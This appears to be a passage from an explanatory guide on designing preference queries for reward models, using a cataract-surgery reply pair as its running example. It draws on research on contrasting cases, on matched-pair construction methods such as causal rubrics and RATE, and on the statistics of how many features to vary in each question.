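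A larger body of evidence supports learning from similarities. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 336 statistical tests from 57 experiments in which some learners compared two or more cases and others learned another way. On average, the comparison groups scored half a standard deviation higher (d = 0.50), so the average learner who compared cases did better than about 69% of those who did not.

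Most of these experiments used cases that illustrated the same idea, a method Marton considers inadequate. In one, four-year-olds saw a baseball cap and a fedora, both labelled "blicket". They applied the word to a sombrero more readily than to an igloo, although the igloo was similar in shape and colour to the first two hats. Children who had seen only one hat were less sure what the word meant.

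This shows that comparing cases helps, but not that similar cases work better than contrasting ones. In 202 of the tests, the other group studied the same cases one after another, and the advantage was smaller, at 0.37. In many of the remaining tests, the other group saw only one case or had no study period at all. Very few tests compared studying two examples of an idea with studying one example and a near miss (a case that lacks the idea but is otherwise almost identical). The average may also be somewhat inflated, since the effect averaged 0.28 in the six experiments from conference proceedings and 0.59 or more in those from journals.

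The effect depended on what learners looked for:

| Learners looked for | Average effect (d) | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | 0.68 | 198 |
| Similarities and differences | 0.28 | 131 |
| Differences | −0.19 | 7 |

The negative figure comes from a single experiment, so it is weak evidence. The gap between the first two rows is better established, and it fits poorly with a rule that people should attend only to differences. The gap probably arose because most of the experiments used both cases to illustrate a single concept or procedure, so people had to notice what the cases shared, and the differences were incidental. In a contrast pair, the property of interest is the difference, so looking only for similarities would lead people away from it. Alfieri and colleagues recommend looking for similarities when both cases show the same idea, and they note that few of the experiments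 tested whether people could tell two ideas apart.

Similarities can still help people find a difference. Alfieri and colleagues suggest that a biology teacher explaining the difference between plants and fungi should first ask what a cactus and yeast have in common. Once pupils have matched the shared features, they can more easily see the important differences. This suggests giving both cataract replies the same sentences in the same order, so that the extra statement about disagreement stands out.

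### The same examples with a different task

Alfieri and colleagues found the largest effect, 1.18, when learners received the general principle after comparing the cases, and an effect of 0.37 when they received it beforehand. But all 29 tests used to calculate the larger figure come from one 1998 paper by Schwartz and Bransford, and the learners who received the principle beforehand were in different experiments with different materials.

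In a later study that kept the materials the same, *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases* (2011), Schwartz, Chase and colleagues taught density to 128 pupils aged about 13 with a worksheet about three companies that transport clowns by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes but always packed its clowns equally tightly, at one, two or three per compartment. Some buses held the same number of clowns in different amounts of space, which showed that counting clowns wasn't enough to tell how tightly they were packed.

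Half the pupils learned the formula for density first and then applied it to the buses. The other half had to invent a "crowdedness index" that would work for every company, and heard the standard explanation only after three more such exercises. A day after the clown worksheet, all the pupils redrew it from memory. Three weeks after the lessons ended, they described the stiffness of some trampolines, a new problem that also depends on a ratio.

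| Measure | Invented first | Learned formula first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios preserved in the redrawn worksheet | 75.5% | 52.3% |
| Surface details recalled | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Ratios used for the trampolines | 53.5% | 23.0% |
| Ordinary word problems solved | 70.1% | 75.2% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows were not statistically significant. So the pupils who learned the formula first could use it just as well, but they were less likely to see the ratio in the buses or recognise one in a new setting. A second experiment with 120 pupils had similar results, and the benefit did not depend on pupils' previous science grades.

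Videos of 24 pairs of pupils in the second experiment suggest why. Pairs inventing an index switched their attention between companies about 20 times on average, while pairs with the formula switched 6 times. One pair with the formula first wrote it down and then worked out which numbers to put into it. Switching often did not guarantee success, since the inventing pair that switched most, 42 times, never found the pattern.

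Both groups had the same carefully designed contrasts, so the examples can't explain the difference in what they learned. People answering a preference question may likewise judge each reply separately and never compare the two. Asking which reply is better encourages a comparison, but people can answer from an overall impression without working out how the replies differ.

### Examples that permit only one interpretation

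There is no settled method for choosing contrasting examples. In *Designing Contrasting Cases for Inductive Learning* (2014), its description of a grant to Schwartz, the US Institute of Education Sciences noted that there was no tested theory and that people often chose examples by intuition. However, *Theory of Instruction* (1982), by Siegfried Engelmann and Douglas Carnine, does give rules for designing sequences of examples meant to be consistent with only one interpretation, which they called "faultless communication".

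Two of their rules work together. The difference rule puts two nearly identical items side by side and gives them different labels. The sameness rule puts two very different items side by side and gives them the same label. (Other rules cover matters such as consistent wording and the order of test items.) Suppose a designer wants to teach a new judge what "candid about uncertainty" means:

| Reply | States that something is unsettled | Topic | Label |
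|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Cataract surgery | Candid |
| 2 | No | Cataract surgery | Not candid |
| 3 | Yes | Car repair | Candid |

The judge could conclude from replies 1 and 3 alone that every reply is candid, like the child who thinks "dog" means any animal. Reply 2 rules this out. The judge could also conclude from replies 1 and 2 alone that the label applies only to medical doubts, but reply 3 rules that out. Contrast keeps the learner from making the category too broad and generalisation keeps them from making it too narrow, which helps explain why researchers have found benefits from both.

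Preference queries need both for the same reason. Choosing reply 1 over reply 2 is evidence that people value candour in advice about cataract surgery. Only pairs on other topics can show whether they value it there too.

Engelmann and Carnine worked out their rules by asking which interpretations a set of examples leaves open. This assumes that the learner takes in every example, but the pupils with the density formula show that real learners may not. The rules are therefore better for checking a set of examples than for predicting what people will learn from it.

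In *All Other Things Being Equal* (1999), Zhe Chen and David Klahr studied whether 87 children aged about seven to ten could set up comparisons that varied only one feature. In one task, the children set up two ramps to find out whether a feature such as steepness affected how far a ball rolled. They could also change the surface, the starting point and the ball. Children often change several of these at once, and then they can't tell which one made the difference.

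One group of children received an explanation of why bad tests fail, with examples of good and bad tests, and answered questions about the tests they designed. A second group answered the questions without the explanation, and a third received neither. The explanation and questions together improved the children's tests, but the questions alone did not. The oldest children could still apply the idea to new problems seven months later.

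Telling children the principle directly was effective in this study, which seems to conflict with the clown experiments. A later study by Klahr and Nigam also favoured direct teaching of this skill. Schwartz and colleagues discuss that study and suggest that telling learners first works well for procedures, such as how to set up a fair test, and less well for seeing the structure of a phenomenon. Writing contrast pairs is a procedure of this kind, so it makes sense to train the people who write them. Relying on respondents to spot a confound and correct for it would also be unwise, though adults may do better than the children in this study.

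### How questioning a person differs from teaching one

In all these studies, the person who sees the contrast is the learner, and the researcher knows the right answer. In a preference query, the machine is the learner, and the person supplies an answer that nobody can mark as right or wrong. Some labelling software applies variation theory with the machine as the learner, but studies of schoolchildren are weak evidence about how a reward model learns. The argument that contrast pairs help a machine learn relies instead on the difference vectors and on experiments with reward models, such as the one in which correlated features reduced accuracy.

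How a contrast helps a person depends on what they already value and notice. Mira, who values candour, may notice a statement of doubt in any reply. If so, she would learn nothing from a contrast pair, but it would still keep her dislike of length from affecting her answer.

The classroom evidence is more relevant if Mira is reading quickly. In the model that multiplies each weight by the attention a feature receives, she chooses the candid reply 62% of the time at half attention and 73% at full attention. A cleaner contrast could move her from 62% towards 73%, but it might not. Lo gives the example of an English lesson that compared "The man who has big eyes has a lovely girl friend" with "The man has a lovely girl friend who has big eyes". The teacher had changed only the position of one clause, but pupils could easily miss that the meaning had changed too. Lo's remedy is to ask them who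 has big eyes. A query designer can similarly check whether the person noticed the difference by asking, after the choice, which reply said that surgeons disagree.

The hardest case is someone who has no settled view. A patient may never have considered whether they want to hear about disagreements among surgeons, and may form an opinion only when they see the two replies together. Seeing options together can change which one people prefer, as Christopher Hsee showed in a 1996 experiment with second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, offers were higher for the intact one, probably because they had no way to judge whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

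A long series of pairs that differ only in candour could teach people to look for candour, much as pupils learned from the auction to look for supply and demand. Teachers want pupils to notice new things, but in a preference study this may mean that the questions have changed people's answers. The estimated weight on candour could then be higher than the weight people give it in everyday use, when they see a single reply with nothing beside it.

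Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The contrast pair is appropriate if a designer wants people's judgement once they have seen what is at stake. To predict how satisfied users will be with the replies they receive, the designer should also show each reply to a separate group, ask for a rating, and see whether the candid version still gets the higher rating.

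## Building two options that differ in one respect

After naming the target value and listing its likely confounds, a designer can either search a large collection for two options that differ only in that value or create the second option by changing the first. Searching works well for robots, because a program can compute the features of a movement exactly. Text usually needs rewriting, which tends to change more than the designer wanted.

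### Searching a bank of robot movements

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. They built a bank of 50,000 trajectories (full paths of movement) by picking 5,000 random pairs of start and end positions and bending the path between each pair in ten random ways. Four features mattered for the task: the cup's distance from the laptop, its distance from the person, its height above the table and how upright it stayed.

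Suppose a designer wants to isolate distance from the person. They first divide each feature by its standard deviation across the bank, which puts all the features on a comparable scale. They can then search for a contrast pair with a simple rule, where d is the difference vector:

choose the pair with the largest |d for the target|, among pairs where |d| ≤ tolerance for every other feature

Good matches become scarce as the list of features grows. Merker and colleagues drew their queries from 30,000 of the trajectories, which form about 450 million pairs. Suppose the designer wants pairs that differ by at least 2 standard deviations on the target feature and by at most 0.1 on each of three others. If the features were independent and normally distributed, about 13,000 pairs would qualify. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and matching the cup's distance from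 each of those too would reduce the expected number of qualifying pairs to about 0.1. It is therefore better to match only the features that people might care about.

If the bank still has no suitable pair, the designer can change the scene. In *CRED* (2026), the program chooses an environment, generates two trajectories in it and asks which one the person prefers. The same path can have different features in different environments, for example if the terrain differs. A designer could likewise move the laptop until two otherwise similar paths pass it at different distances.

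Merker and colleagues had a program choose the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the feature weights, rather than matching features explicitly. They set the initial uncertainty low for features that earlier demonstrations had covered well and high for those the demonstrations had neglected, so the program tended to choose pairs that differed on the neglected features. In simulations, this scored 13.0% higher after five queries than the standard method, which relies on the demonstrations for every feature. But the program can still choose pairs that differ on features whose weights it treats as known. If one of those weights is wrong, the error can distort the estimate for the target, which is a reason to prefer explicit matching when the bank allows it.

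### Picking two replies from a pool

A similar search is possible with text. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score each pair of replies to the same question by comparing the difference they want with the total difference:

score = wanted difference / (total difference + 1)

One method measures the wanted difference between two replies as the gap in their quality according to an existing reward model, rescaled with the logistic function. It measures the total difference as the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other plus the gap between the probabilities the chatbot assigns them. A designer studying candour would replace the quality gap with the gap in candour.

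Huang and Goyal tested the rule by training small chatbots on the pairs it selected from five replies per question. In one test, using replies from the language model Mistral-7B, the trained chatbot beat a GPT-4 model's answers 21.73% of the time, compared with 19.43% for a chatbot trained on the pairs with the largest quality gap.

In a test where the chatbot had written the replies itself, they also tried removing parts of the formula. When they removed the wanted difference, the rule selected nearly identical replies, and the win rate fell from 22.41% to 14.81%. The untrained chatbot scored 12.57%. Removing either measure of total difference did not reduce the win rate by much, and removing the edit count raised it slightly. In that test, at least, having enough of the wanted difference mattered more than keeping the replies similar overall.

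### The cataract pair, written out

If the pool contains no short candid reply, someone has to write one. The table shows a first attempt at the cataract pair and a repaired version.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Wait one month before you swim. Pool water can carry germs into the eye while the cut is healing. Surgeons disagree about how long this wait needs to be: some let people back into the pool after two weeks, and others ask for six. The cut is only a few millimetres long and closes without stitches in most people, but it needs time to seal before water touches it. | Wait one month before you swim. Pool water can carry germs into the eye while the cut is healing. |
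| Repaired | Wait one month before you swim. Pool water can carry germs into the eye while the cut is healing. Surgeons disagree about how long this wait needs to be. | Wait one month before you swim. Pool water can carry germs into the eye while the cut is healing. The same wait applies to lakes, rivers and the sea. |

In the first draft, reply A has one more statement of doubt and fifty more words than reply B, so this is the (1, 1) pair. Half of the extra words describe the cut and are unrelated to candour. The revised draft removes them, shortens the disagreement to ten words, and adds a ten-word sentence to reply B in the same place. Both replies now have 29 words, and the difference vector is (1, 0).

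Adding fifty words of detail to reply B would also have made the replies the same length. But people might then have chosen based on whether they found the detail useful, so it is better to keep the filler short.

The filler's content matters too. "Surgeons give this advice to everyone who has the operation" also has ten words, but it implies that surgeons agree, so respondents would be comparing a candid reply with a misleading one. The sentence about lakes avoids this, although a patient planning a beach holiday may find it useful. A designer can reduce the influence of any one filler by writing several pairs with a different filler in each.

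### The causal rubrics method

Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be slow. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, automated the work with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their aim was to train reward models that respond to real quality and ignore things like length and formatting. The method has five steps:

1. The language model names five attributes that should determine how good an answer is, such as factuality and relevance. Srivastava and colleagues call these causal attributes.
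2. The language model rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one causal attribute, with instructions to change as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the label favours whichever is better on that attribute.
3. The researchers take two answers to one question, place them under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data judges the new pairs, and the researchers keep those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
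5. They train a new reward model on the original and remaining new pairs, about 3.5 times as many as they started with.

The tie-labelled pairs teach indifference to irrelevant attributes. Suppose the two first-draft cataract replies appear under a question about changing a tyre. Neither reply helps, so a reward model that scores the longer one higher is probably responding to length or style. Training discourages this with a penalty:

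tie penalty = −½ × [log(probability of choosing A) + log(probability of choosing B)]

The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%, and rises to 1.55 if the two scores differ by 3. With this approach, nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes beforehand.

Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with training on the original data alone and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers borrowed from other questions. The table shows how often a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B picked the better of two answers. The UltraFeedback pairs resemble the original training data, which came from the same dataset. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models, and reWordBench repeats it after changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or extra spaces around punctuation.

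| Test | Original data only | RRM | Causal rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.55% | 75.20% | 74.02% |
| RewardBench, overall | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| RewardBench, safety questions | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% |
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% |
| reWordBench | 59.97% | 64.68% | 72.71% |

The method had no advantage on familiar pairs. These results are for a reward model that reads both answers together. With a model that scores each answer separately, the overall lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and RRM did better on hard chat questions. The tie-labelled pairs seem important, because every version of the method that included some kind of tie outperformed a version with only the one-attribute rewrites.

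A designer studying people's values can use this method's rewriting but not its labels, because no one is asked which reply they prefer in the new pairs. Srivastava and colleagues instead assign the labels by assuming that true preferences depend only on the causal attributes. This is reasonable for factuality, but a designer studying candour does not yet know whether people want it and has to ask them. The tie labels could also be wrong for some people. Tom, for example, likes longer replies, but training on ties would push the reward model to ignore length.

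Their theoretical argument also assumes that changing a causal attribute doesn't change the irrelevant ones. They acknowledge that this can fail in practice, for example when a clearer answer is also longer, and they use the tie-labelled pairs partly to address that.

### Side effects of rewriting

Candour has the same problem, since saying that surgeons disagree makes the text longer. Peng and colleagues similarly warn that swapping one property of a text, such as its toxicity, may be difficult. Language models also make changes unrelated to the request. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change.

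Their method, RATE, measures how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores. The obvious approach is to remove the attribute from a reply and compare the scores of the original and the rewrite. RATE adds another step, in which the language model rewrites the rewrite to restore the attribute:

effect = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

Both texts have now been through the language model, so tidying that happens in either direction should cancel out.

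Reber and colleagues tested this by estimating how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two texts would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across the dataset, adding more typos made the estimate from comparing originals with their first rewrites increasingly wrong, while the estimate from RATE, which compares the two rewrites, stayed near zero.

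RATE does not remove side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the first-draft reply A also contains three typos, and a language model removes the disagreement and then restores it:

| Version of reply A | Candour | Length | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First rewrite, disagreement removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rewrite, disagreement restored | 1 | 1 | 0 |

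Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a difference of (1, 1, 3). Comparing the two rewrites gives (1, 1, 0), which rules out the typos as an explanation but not the extra length. For Mira, who dislikes long replies, the estimated effect of candour would be 0.5 instead of 1. Reber and colleagues state this limit as an assumption that unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. They also assume that the effect of those changes on the score adds to the effect of the attribute.

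RATE was made to measure reward models, but a designer can use the same idea to build queries by showing people the two rewrites instead of the original and one rewrite. The designer has to control length separately, for example with a word limit for both versions or a filler sentence like the one about lakes.

The starting reply may also matter. Reber and colleagues found that removing an attribute from replies that have it can have a different effect from adding it to replies that lack it. A designer who only adds candour to replies that lack it learns how people value it in those replies, and should also build some pairs by removing it from candid ones.

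### Mocha and its user study

People who label data can also benefit from carefully altered examples. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) describes Mocha, a labelling tool based on variation theory. As the user labels sentences, Mocha learns simple rules from them, then generates new sentences that still fit a rule but should probably have a different label.

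A user sorting restaurant reviews might label "Breakfast was delicious" as being about the product. From this and similar examples, Mocha learns that sentences containing words like "delicious" or "good" are about the product. A language model then suggests phrases that fit the rule but concern price, such as "good but overpriced", and works them into the sentence with as few other changes as possible. The user labels the new sentence, which Mocha shows with the changed words in black and the rest in grey.

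This can expose a confound. In one participant's case, Mocha had learned to treat the word "sister" as a sign that a story passage was fearful. The participant labelled generated passages that mentioned a sister but expressed other emotions, and Mocha eventually switched to a rule based on words like "frighten".

In the user study, 18 people each tried three versions of the tool for 25 minutes. On average they labelled 70.8 items with ordinary generated examples, 69.7 with examples based on variation theory, and 84.6 when those examples also had the changes highlighted. They worked through each batch of examples significantly faster with highlighting, but variation theory alone made no significant difference to speed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues argue that variation theory was still necessary because highlighting depends on small, systematic changes. They did not test highlighting on ordinary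 examples, so the study doesn't show whether they are right.

The trained models also improved for 16 of the 18 participants. Across all 18, the average F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of correct labels it finds, rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The comparison models were trained without any of the generated examples, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

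Highlighting may have a drawback in preference queries. Participants tended to skip the grey text, and some changed their minds about what a label meant after seeing the altered versions. That suits a tool meant to help people clarify their definitions, but it could make a preference query more likely to change people's answers.

### Options that are too alike

Two replies can be so similar that they don't differ on the target value. This often happens when both come from chatbots that tend to respond in similar ways. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, their choices can't show which kind they prefer.

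To find out how common the problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express different values. Two of the contrasts came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One sets tradition and religion against secular reasoning, and the other sets economic and physical security against self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression.

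Preference datasets usually offer people up to four replies that models generate independently. Only 15% of these sets of replies contained at least one that leaned towards tradition, and 30% contained at least one that leaned towards security. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably increase the variety of values, because differently worded replies can still express the same ones.

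Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply in a set makes similar replies less likely to appear in it. They told a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn a preference from the resulting data. A language model judged the replies, always choosing the one closer to a given value, such as tradition. They trained chatbots on these choices and measured how often the trained version expressed the value more strongly than the original. With independently generated replies, it did so close to 50% of the time, even when the replies came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated replies from one model, the rate was about 70–90%. They then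 used the method for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

The instruction is too broad to isolate one value because it doesn't name one, so the replies can differ in many ways at once. This may help explain why the replies about sustainability in Community Alignment were often irrelevant to what people had asked. A designer can still have the model write both replies together but should specify which value should differ and what must stay the same. For the cataract pair, the instruction could ask for two replies of equal length with the same advice, only one of which says that surgeons disagree.

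### How large to make the difference

If the difference in the target is too small, people's choices are close to coin flips. If it is too large, nearly everyone makes the same choice, which shows the direction of the preference but not its strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard error of the estimated weight from n answers to a matched pair is approximately:

standard error = 1 / √(n × d² × p × (1 − p))

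Here d is the difference in the target feature, and p is the probability of choosing the option with more of it. Suppose someone has a weight of 1 on the coffee cup's distance from a person, measured in standard deviations. The table shows how many answers would bring the standard error down to 0.2.

| Difference in distance | Share choosing the greater distance | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 1,625 |
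| 1 | 73% | 127 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 57 |
| 5 | 99% | 150 |

The most efficient difference is the one at which about 92% of answers agree, whatever the weight is. Since the designer does not know the weight in advance, a small pilot can help find a suitable size. In this example, a difference that is much too small is less efficient than one that is twice the ideal size.

People also have to be able to perceive the difference, which the formula does not measure. In robotics, the two movements in a query usually come from the same policy (the rules for how the robot acts), so they can be hard to tell apart. *DAPPER* (2025) takes them from different policies and encourages those policies to have distinct features.

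With text, larger differences bring more side effects. Going from one statement of doubt to five would require a lot of filler in the other reply. It would also make the candid reply strange, because few patients expect five disputes about when they can swim. People might then reject the reply for being odd, and the designer would underestimate how much they value candour. It is sensible to start with one clear statement and add a second if people in the pilot miss it.

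Queries sometimes need bad options, which are different from strange ones. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because running arbitrary movements on a real robot would be unsafe. A safety filter would have left only acceptable movements, and they cite evidence that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

The designer can check whether replies are realistic by showing them to judges one at a time, mixed with ordinary chatbot replies, and asking which ones seem artificial. If a matched reply seems artificial to them, the designer can choose a question that suits it better or accept a slightly looser match. A remaining length difference of ten words would change Mira's reward by only 0.1, compared with 1 for the statement of disagreement, and would lower her chance of choosing the candid reply from 73% to 71%. Recording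 a difference that small and allowing for it in the analysis is better than using an unrealistic sentence to make the lengths equal.

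## How many features to vary in one question

Asking people to choose between two replies that differ only in candour gives no information about how much they care about length, warmth or anything else. This looks statistically inefficient, because one answer about a well-chosen pair can help estimate how much people care about several features at once. The usual justification is that people answer simpler questions more reliably. A short calculation shows how much more reliable the answers must be to make up for the lost information.

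### What one-feature pairs cost

Suppose a designer can ask four questions to learn the weights on both candour and length. One design changes a single feature in each question. Another changes both features in every question, making the more candid reply longer in two questions and shorter in the other two.

| Question | One-feature design | Balanced design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
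| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

The earlier formula for a weight's standard error extends to both designs, because the features are uncorrelated across the questions in each. It can be written in two steps:

information about a weight = sum over all questions of d² × p × (1 − p)

variance of the estimate = 1 / information

As before, d is the difference in that feature and p is the probability of choosing reply A. The variance is the square of the standard error. If people are close to indifferent, p is about 50% and p × (1 − p) is about 1/4. Only two questions in the one-feature design vary candour, so the information is 1/2 and the variance is 2. All four questions in the balanced design vary it, so the variance is 1. The variances for length are the same.

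Four answers are far too few for a real estimate, but the ratio is the same for larger samples. With 400 questions, the standard errors are 0.14 for the one-feature design and 0.10 for the balanced design. The gap grows with the number of features. With k features and n questions, the one-feature design gives each feature only n/k questions, so its variance is 4k/n, compared with 4/n for the balanced design. A designer studying five features one at a time would need five times as many answers to get the same precision.

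This objection applies to studies that estimate the weights on several values. A designer who only wants the weight on candour can make all four questions (1, 0), which gives a variance of 1, the same as the balanced design. So with only one target value, holding the other features equal loses no precision, as long as the replies can be matched.

### The break-even point

Questions that vary several features are harder, so people may answer them less consistently. Let c be people's choice consistency on the harder questions divided by their consistency on the easier ones. Since answers measure weights only relative to consistency, someone with c = 0.5 chooses as if they cared half as much about everything. The information falls with the square of c:

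variance with balanced questions = 4 / (n × c²)

variance with one-feature questions = 4k / n

The two are equal when c = 1/√k. With two features, the balanced design loses its advantage if consistency on the harder questions is below 71% of that on the easier ones. The threshold is 58% with three features and 45% with five.

Designs in between vary m of the k features in each question and rotate which features vary. Their variance is 4k / (n × m × c²), so the best m maximizes m × c².

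These formulas assume that people are nearly indifferent between the options. If each of five features instead has a weight of 1, many of the balanced questions have one option that is much better overall, and nearly everyone picks it. This reduces the advantage of the balanced design from 5 to about 2.9. The break-even point only falls from 0.45 to 0.44, because less consistent people give fewer of these predictable answers.

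The calculation also assumes that both designs use feature differences of the same size, that all questions take equally long to answer, and that the reward is a weighted sum. If Mira valued candour only in short replies, the balanced design would give a blend of her candour weights for short and long replies. Pairs matched at 29 words would give her candour weight for replies of that length.

### Confounds that cancel across questions

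Length differs in every pair of the balanced design, yet it does not distort the estimate for candour. The products of the candour and length differences are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so an audit of the whole set would find no correlation. Mira's reward difference is 0.5 on the (1, 1) pairs and 1.5 on the (1, −1) pairs. The average of these is 1, her weight on candour. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives −0.5, her weight on length. For Tom, the same calculations give 0 for candour and 0.5 for length.

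Balancing the features across a set of questions removes confounding from the set as a whole, but each pair is still confounded. A single answer doesn't show whether candour or length mattered, and the set can become unbalanced if people quit halfway through.

The method also works only if people treat length the same way in both kinds of pair. Suppose Mira overlooks the extra length when the candid reply is longer, but notices it when the other reply is longer. Her reward differences become 1 and 1.5, and the designer estimates her weight on candour as 1.25 instead of 1. In a matched pair, it would not matter whether she noticed length.

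Balanced variation does not need filler. A designer who cannot make two replies equally long without padding one can instead make the candid reply longer in some pairs and shorter in others.

### A survey experiment on overlap

Health economists often use discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose between options described by a fixed list of features. Some of these surveys use overlap, giving both options the same level of a feature so that it cannot affect the choice. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested overlap with 3,320 adults in the Netherlands in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*.

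Jonker and colleagues asked each person up to 21 questions about which of two states of health they would prefer. The states had five dimensions (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety), each with five levels, from no problems to the worst. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the survey. In two versions, all five dimensions could differ between the states. In the other three, only two dimensions differed. Some versions also used colour, either to highlight the dimensions that differed or to mark worse levels in darker purple.

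The last column of the table applies the m × c² rule to their results.

| Dimensions that differ | Colour | Quit during the questions | Relative consistency (c) | m × c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 13.7% | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 5 | Shades of purple | 9.8% | 0.76 | 2.9 |
| 2 | None | 9.6% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.23 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.25 | 3.1 |

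Overlap alone raised consistency by 33%, and overlap with colour raised it by 64% to 67%. Colour without overlap had almost no effect on consistency, although fewer people quit. People who saw overlap also found it easier to choose and, unlike the other groups, did not need the first few questions to warm up.

By the m × c² rule, overlap alone did not make up for the information lost, but overlap with colour narrowly did. The rule is only a rough guide here because software chose the combinations of levels to make each design as informative as possible, so the differences were not all the same size. The rule also leaves out the benefit of lower dropout rates. Jonker and colleagues suspect that three matching dimensions out of five is more than the ideal number.

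Their consistency figures depend on the assumption that the five groups had the same underlying preferences, since the data cannot separate weights from consistency. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable, and relaxing it barely changed the results. But the layout affected the estimated weights somewhat. Overlap reduced the emphasis on the first and last dimensions in the list, which tend to get the most attention. Highlighting increased the emphasis on severe problems and reduced it on moderate ones.

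Even the simplest of these questions varied two dimensions, so the experiment did not directly test contrast pairs. A health question that varied only one dimension would usually have an obvious answer, because hardly anyone prefers more pain when everything else is equal. One-feature pairs are more useful for asking about candour or longer replies, because people disagree about whether they want them. In a study of several values, one-feature questions would have to raise consistency by another 41% to do as well as two-feature questions, and the experiment does not show whether they would.

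### Features that people ignore

Part of the gain from overlap probably comes from people paying attention to more dimensions. In a companion analysis, the same team estimated that people took into account an average of two of the five dimensions without overlap or colour, three with either one, and four with both.

Overlap helps because it can remove the difference someone would otherwise rely on. If a person always picks the state with less pain, their choices show nothing about how they value mobility until both states have equal pain. Similarly, if someone always picks the shorter reply, a designer learns how they value candour only when the replies are the same length.

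Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, used eye-tracking to see which features people skipped. They asked 32 university staff and students to choose between a conventional medicine, a complementary one and neither, and described the medicines with three to eight features. The number of features was a better predictor than time pressure, age or education of how many features people never looked at. Most people also skipped a different number of features from one question to the next, so a designer cannot measure what someone ignores once and use that to correct all their answers.

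More informative questions can also be harder in other ways. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 experiments on two types of product, which varied the number of features and the sizes of the differences. People answered less consistently as the designs became more statistically efficient, regardless of the number of features.

Colour can lead people to take new shortcuts. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports interviews in which some Australian adults counted colours instead of reading the descriptions, and some skipped features with matching colours. Some also missed differences in how long a health state lasted, perhaps because that part of the question had no colour. If a designer highlights candour but not length, people may overlook any remaining difference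 in length.

### Why trade-offs are difficult

The number of varying features is only part of what makes a question hard. A reply that is more candid, kinder and better organised than another is an easy choice for someone who likes all three. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that the difficulty comes from having to weigh advantages against disadvantages. They measure how easy a comparison is with a ratio:

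ease = |total difference in reward| / sum of |weight × difference| over all features

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, and it falls towards 0 as the advantages and disadvantages cancel out. In one of their examples, three features have equal weights, and one option scores (10, 7, 9) while the other scores (3, 15, 5). The differences are 7, −8 and 4, so the ratio is 3/19, or 0.16. Changing the first option to (3, 14, 9) keeps its total the same but changes the differences to 0, −1 and 4, which raises the ratio to 0.6.

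Shubatt and Yang tested this by asking people to find the cheaper of two phone plans for a customer with known data use. The plans had two to four kinds of fee, and each person answered some of the questions twice. When one plan was better or nearly better on every fee, people changed their answer about 5% of the time. They changed it more than four times as often on the questions with the lowest ratios. The pattern remained after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in total cost, so smaller cost differences on the hard questions don't fully explain it.

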